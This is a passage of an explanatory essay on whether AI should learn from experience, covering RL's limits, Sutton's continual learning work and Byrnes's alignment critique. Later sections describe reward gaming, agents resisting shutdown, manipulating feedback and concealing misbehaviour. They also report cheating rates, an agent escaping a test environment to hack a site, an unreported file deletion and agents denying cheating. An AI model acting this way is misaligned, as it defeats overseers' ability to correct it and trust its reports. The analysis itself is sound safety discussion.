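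Lock-in remains a reasonable worry. Javed says a new kind of learning algorithm will perform worse before it performs better, and that large laboratories can't accept this because they have products to sell. That would explain why they haven't tried his approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach works.

### Is human data a ceiling?

If human data limits what an LLM can become, reinforcement learning should improve it only within bounds set by pretraining. DeepSeek-R1 made this easier to test. Its developers introduced a "zero" setting, R1-Zero, in which they applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Other researchers soon copied the method on smaller models.

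Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared such models with the base models they came from. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). When k is large, pass@k therefore detects abilities that a model has but rarely shows. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

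| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve given many attempts. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, a similarly trained model solved 19, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 problems it rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning made good reasoning more frequent but didn't create new kinds of reasoning.

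The decline is weaker evidence than the improvement. Between steps 150 and 450, one-attempt success rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only about three points on the test problems. The model was increasingly fitting a small training set, which could have narrowed its range. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three left pass@256 slightly higher than the base model's. In all these experiments, the model answered once and was graded, without using the result to try again. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities, and cite Silver and Sutton's essay for the idea.

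There is a simple reason why reward might fail to extend a model's range. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it using GRPO, a common training algorithm. For each problem the model makes a group of attempts, and the algorithm scores each one against the others:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

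If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the successful reasoning more likely. If the problem is beyond the model's ability and all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The same reasoning explains why pretraining is so useful. A network with random weights would practically never produce a correct olympiad solution, so it would have no success to reinforce. AlphaZero avoided this difficulty because it played Go against itself, and one side always won, however badly both played. But a network's attempts at a mathematics problem or an office job can all fail.

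Cai and colleagues got past the limit by adding a little imitation. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to a small number of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models of about 8 billion weights or fewer, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The improvement depended on the teacher's help, so it does little to support learning from experience alone.

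Other researchers found that reward can be enough to widen the range of what a model can produce. *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, argues in reply that a longer and more carefully controlled run can do this. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at several points during pretraining. The model's range widened, and it narrowed only when they fine-tuned the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. This conflicts with the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who had also skipped that fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that Qwen's developers had already included many worked solutions in pretraining.

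Results are more consistent in experiments that control what a model has read. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could reliably carry a skill over to a new context, but only if pretraining had included at least some exposure to that context. Training on specially chosen data between pretraining and reinforcement learning improved results on hard, unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes a division of labour in which the intermediate data supplies missing basic skills and reinforcement learning combines and strengthens them.

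Strengthening existing skills can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at simple steps, which lets it complete chains of reasoning it previously couldn't. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so for practical purposes it can't do the task. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will complete the task about 12% of the time.

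The improvement can also be shallower than it looks. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which starting the answer with a short cue, such as "Alright", gave a Qwen3 model much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without that training. The question is still debated, and most of the detailed evidence comes from small models working on mathematics and code. So far the evidence favours Patel's view on where to start. Human data gives a model initial abilities that reward can strengthen. It also limits what short reinforcement learning runs achieve, but developers have found several ways to raise that limit.

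### Oak Lab

The disagreement had narrowed by the summer of 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Sutton had left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with Javed. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton called LLMs "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, worth perhaps 20 or 25% of intelligence, and said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed went further, saying that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked. He objected that the model stops learning when people start using it.

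Companies can already update a model's weights after release. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with the model that suggests code as a programmer types. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update from all of it. He accepts that this is continual learning but considers it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. Cursor needs the large batch because updating a network on a single example can damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

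Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable". The first part of his cure is a separate step size for every weight. In simplified form, each update is

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

where the gradient shows how changing that weight would affect the error. If all the weights have the same step size, one surprising example can disturb knowledge throughout the network. Sutton wants the network to learn a step size for each weight along with the weight itself. Most would become tiny, which would protect old knowledge, and a new example would mainly change the few weights that still had large ones.

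The second part is continual backpropagation. Training with backpropagation, the standard way to calculate those gradients, starts from varied random weights, from which the network can develop many possible features. Sutton says long training uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation keeps adding a few units with new random weights, and ordinary training then tests whether they are useful. Sutton and his colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on long sequences of tasks, such as telling one pair of image categories apart and then another. Standard networks gradually lost their ability to learn new tasks, while those trained with continual backpropagation kept it.

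That experiment dealt with networks losing the ability to learn new tasks. Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old tasks, is a separate problem, and a network can have either one without the other. Sutton needs both parts of the cure to work together, and told Sequoia Capital that he hoped to achieve this in the next couple of years. According to Javed, developers couldn't add the cure to an existing LLM, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning. They would have to train a new foundation model, though it could still learn from human text.

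Sutton sets stricter requirements in these interviews than in the essay he wrote with Silver. The essay counts adaptation within the context window as learning from experience, but Sutton now dismisses assistants that remember things about their users because "their weights never change". The essay's main example, AlphaProof, began with a pretrained language model, which Sutton told Patel was the wrong place to start. The essay also describes current technology as a sufficient foundation, given the right algorithms, but Constantin reports that when Sutton announced Oak Lab, he called today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "a thorough reworking".

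## Can rewards taken from the world be kept in line with what people want?

Silver and Sutton want agents to go on learning from reward after people start using them. Such an agent keeps changing to earn more reward, so a badly chosen reward can keep making its behaviour worse. They expect plenty of rewards to choose from, including measures of profit, exam results, energy consumption, hunger and "likes". They also mention a hypothesis that maximising one of these in a complex world might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal can require many skills. But they accept that an agent maximising one fixed measure doesn't seem like something users could steer towards whatever they wanted.

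### The two-level scheme

Silver and Sutton's solution is to make the reward adjustable. A neural network takes in the user's goal, the user's dealings with the agent and signals from the environment, and turns them into a single number for the agent to maximise. For "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that it chooses and combines signals better. Silver and Sutton describe this only in words, as a "bi-level optimisation process". One way to write it in symbols is:

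Lower level: choose the policy π that maximises the expected total of R(g, s; w)

Upper level: choose the weights w that maximise the expected total of h, when the agent follows the policy from the lower level

R is the reward network and w its weights, g is the user's goal, s is everything the network observes, and h is the user's feedback. The lower level learns from plentiful data about the world, and the upper level needs only occasional feedback, so Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of learning.

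Suppose the network has settled on this reward for the fitness goal (all the numbers here are invented):

reward = a × (thousands of steps) + b × (hours of sleep) − c × (resting heart rate)

with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.1.

| Situation | Steps | Sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's advice | 6,000 | 6 hours | 75 | 4.5 |
| After three months of exercise | 9,000 | 7 hours | 65 | 9.5 |
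| No exercise, tracker on a paint shaker | 30,000 | 6 hours | 75 | 28.5 |

The paint shaker example comes from Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes has worked for years on giving reinforcement learning agents the goals their designers intend. Exercise adds 5 points, while the shaker adds 24 without improving anyone's fitness. This is reward gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want.

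The upper level should correct this, because the user will complain and training will then reduce a, the weight on steps. But cutting a from 1 to 0.1 isn't enough, because the shaker then earns 1.5 and exercise 1.4. Exercise earns more only when a falls below about 0.095, and by then real walking hardly counts either. A neural network could do better than this simple formula by learning to count steps only when the heart rate rises with them. That would defeat the shaker, but the agent could still raise its reward by lending the tracker to a runner.

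### The essay's case for safety

Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and anyone who misuses them could do more damage. Agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Automation could also put people out of work.

Silver and Sutton then give three reasons why agents that learn from experience might be safer in other respects. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its hardware breaks or a pandemic changes society, and it could notice that its behaviour is worrying people and stop. Second, people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this with the way people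 revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming the system, and admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Third, physical experiments take time, which may slow down AI self-improvement.

The argument about noticing concern depends on the argument about correcting rewards. A torturer may also be able to detect distress. The agent will stop causing distress only if its reward falls when people are distressed. Silver discussed this point on Google DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. He imagined a system that had human well-being as its overall goal and adjusted its other goals when people showed distress. He added that he did not claim to have the answers, and that getting this right would take "an enormous amount of research".

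### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI will eventually consist of reinforcement learning agents. But he thinks their scheme would make those agents callous, so they would cooperate with people only as long as the agents benefited.

He first objects that agents could game their rewards. A very capable fitness agent could force its user to exercise and prevent them from turning it off. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could acquire money and copies of itself in case they proved useful, or bribe the examiner. If the reward included human feedback, the agent could game that too, by frightening or manipulating the user into giving better feedback. His argument concerns agents that can plan and act in the real world better than people, though these scenarios are far-fetched for a fitness app.

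Even a perfect reward wouldn't determine what the agent wants. An agent judges its plans with its value function, which training has fitted to rewards in familiar situations, and in new situations the value function can disagree with the reward. Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug, which many people refuse because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brains would reward taking it. Some alcoholics even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward. We approve of these choices because we are the agents in the example, but a programmer who had written the reward would see an agent overruling it. Normally a bad result corrects the value function afterwards, but that is too late if the agent's mistake was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward.

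Developers have coped with both problems by trial and error. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. Developers can respond to that by changing the reward or the game and training again. Byrnes expects this method to work for a long time and make a lot of money. It fails when an agent becomes good enough at planning to treat its own correction as an obstacle. An agent that expects its developers to intervene can hide what it is doing until they can no longer stop it. Silver and Sutton's argument about correcting rewards assumes that the agent will let people correct them.

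The last step of Byrnes's argument explains why he doesn't expect ordinary decency to prevent this. Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, so a network trained on the writing of mostly kind people picks up their kindness. A reinforcement learning agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns only that queueing leads to ice cream. It will queue if it already wants ice cream, but it won't start to care about queues or the man. Most people care about fitting in and about each other, which Byrnes attributes to social drives in the brain's reward function. Researchers don't yet know how that part of the brain works, so they can't copy it into an agent.

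Byrnes considers rewarding agents only for short-term results. This might remove their motive for seizing resources, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want from a stream of experience. Researchers at Google DeepMind, where Silver worked, have studied a method called MONA that is meant to stop agents from carrying out effective plans that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton present such plans as an advantage. Byrnes thinks MONA is too restrictive, and believes that a suitable reward function probably exists, although no one has found one.

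### Does the two-level scheme answer him?

Byrnes anticipates that Silver and Sutton will point to the upper level. He pictures two buttons, "good" and "bad", that control how the reward combines perhaps a hundred measurements, such as body mass index, profits and likes. He calls the possible combinations "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because if every one leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help.

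Byrnes admits that he may have misread a vague proposal, and his version is narrower than the essay's. A neural network that takes in the whole interaction could do more than weight a hundred readings. It could, for example, use an LLM's judgement to recognise that a tracker on a paint shaker isn't measuring exercise. Byrnes replies that a learned reward changes how agents game it but doesn't stop them, and he offers to explain how an agent could game any reward function anyone writes down. This challenge doesn't prove that every reward function must fail.

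Another difficulty would remain even with a better network. Silver and Sutton allow in a footnote that the user's feedback could be the agent's overall objective, but an agent with that objective gains by manipulating the feedback. If the agent instead cares only about its current reward, it gains by preventing feedback from changing that reward. The scheme needs an agent that wants to know what the user really thinks, and neither objective gives it a reason to. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there.

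### How much of an agent's behaviour comes from reward?

Byrnes's argument about kindness holds only if nearly all of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, as he acknowledges. That would be true of the "superlearner" that Silver's company plans to build, which would learn without human text, but it is only partly true of today's leading models, because they begin with pretraining on human text. Byrnes counts the apparent niceness of LLMs as some real evidence that they are safe.

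It is still unclear how much reinforcement learning these mixed systems can undergo before they lose what they inherited from people. Byrnes thought in 2025 that ruthless behaviour was already increasing as developers used more reinforcement learning. Later evidence gives this some support, and shows that models rewarded for passing tests don't reliably keep the decency they inherited. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It also describes a July incident in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

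Current agents haven't reached the stage at which Byrnes expects correction to fail. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone, and five in which it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR also thinks that surviving a determined effort to shut them down is well beyond these agents' observed abilities. This safety margin may be shrinking, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

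### Have developers fixed the cheating?

In the comments on his post, Byrnes said the dishonesty of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, was a minor problem that the big companies would correct "in the very near future without any new ideas". The other commenter agreed that fixes would come soon but wondered whether they would last. The commenter suggested that if agents kept writing papers that looked good but didn't work, reward gaming might stop AI from becoming more capable until someone solved it properly.

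As a simple way round this, Byrnes proposed telling the agent to earn a billion dollars and pressing its reward button only after checking that the money is in the bank. This would work until the agent could seize the button. He thought it would not work for alignment research, where nothing is as easy to check as a bank balance and people can mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one.

The prediction of a quick fix has come true for some models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting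 it. These are some of the results, combined from Gray Swan and InternetUA:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The range within Google DeepMind suggests that a low rate takes deliberate work as well as a capable developer. OpenAI and Anthropic had also done worse on a different test a few months earlier, in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute reported on five of their models. The models had to find a hidden piece of text by solving cybersecurity tasks. According to the Chinese report 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, the share of attempts with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4,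 which cheated in 67 of 475. The institute treats such figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The two tests use different tasks, which may explain some of the drop to 0.8%, along with better training.

Silver and Sutton could take the best results as evidence that trial and error works, but Byrnes predicts the same results. He expects developers to keep removing visible misbehaviour, and to see this as success, until an agent learns to conceal it. Falling cheating rates therefore fit both views, although persistently high ones would count against Silver and Sutton.

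The essay doesn't consider that agents working in groups may copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. The agents were learning from what they read, which counts as experience under the essay's broad definition. Vaid's results show that catching a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it. They don't show that correcting the weights would fail, because the rejection was only a label and nobody retrained the agents.

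### The brake on self-improvement

Silver and Sutton's last safety argument applies to progress that relies on physical experience, such as drug trials. But AI research consists largely of writing software and testing it on computers, and AI has already sped that up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

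The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

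Software research does have a brake, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI made researchers ten times as productive but their computing power stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would also require ten times the computing power. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add computing power as its researchers sped up, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) makes a similar allowance for experiments and concludes that researchers may already be working about ten times faster. On either account, progress has sped up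 despite the shortage of computing power. The brake described in the essay may slow medicine but do little to slow the improvement of AI itself.

### Succession to AI

Sutton is less worried than Byrnes about people losing control. He told Patel in 2025 that digital intelligence, or people augmented by it, would inevitably succeed humans. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation represents humanity with a single point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asks whether the threat comes from AIs themselves, which "don't even exist yet", or from a fear that people project onto an unfamiliar other.

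Byrnes points out that the essay reasons in detail about agents that don't exist yet either. Sutton's four reasons concern who will have power, not how they will treat everyone else. Working adults could take everything from their pets and their retired parents, but they don't because they like having them around. Byrnes wants developers to find out how to give AIs that kind of motive before building them. He believes Sutton's denial that he is arguing for human extinction, but thinks Sutton wrongly sees only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it forever under a global dictatorship.

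Silver, by contrast, signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Byrnes welcomes this and has asked Silver to publish pseudocode for a reward function that he thinks might work.
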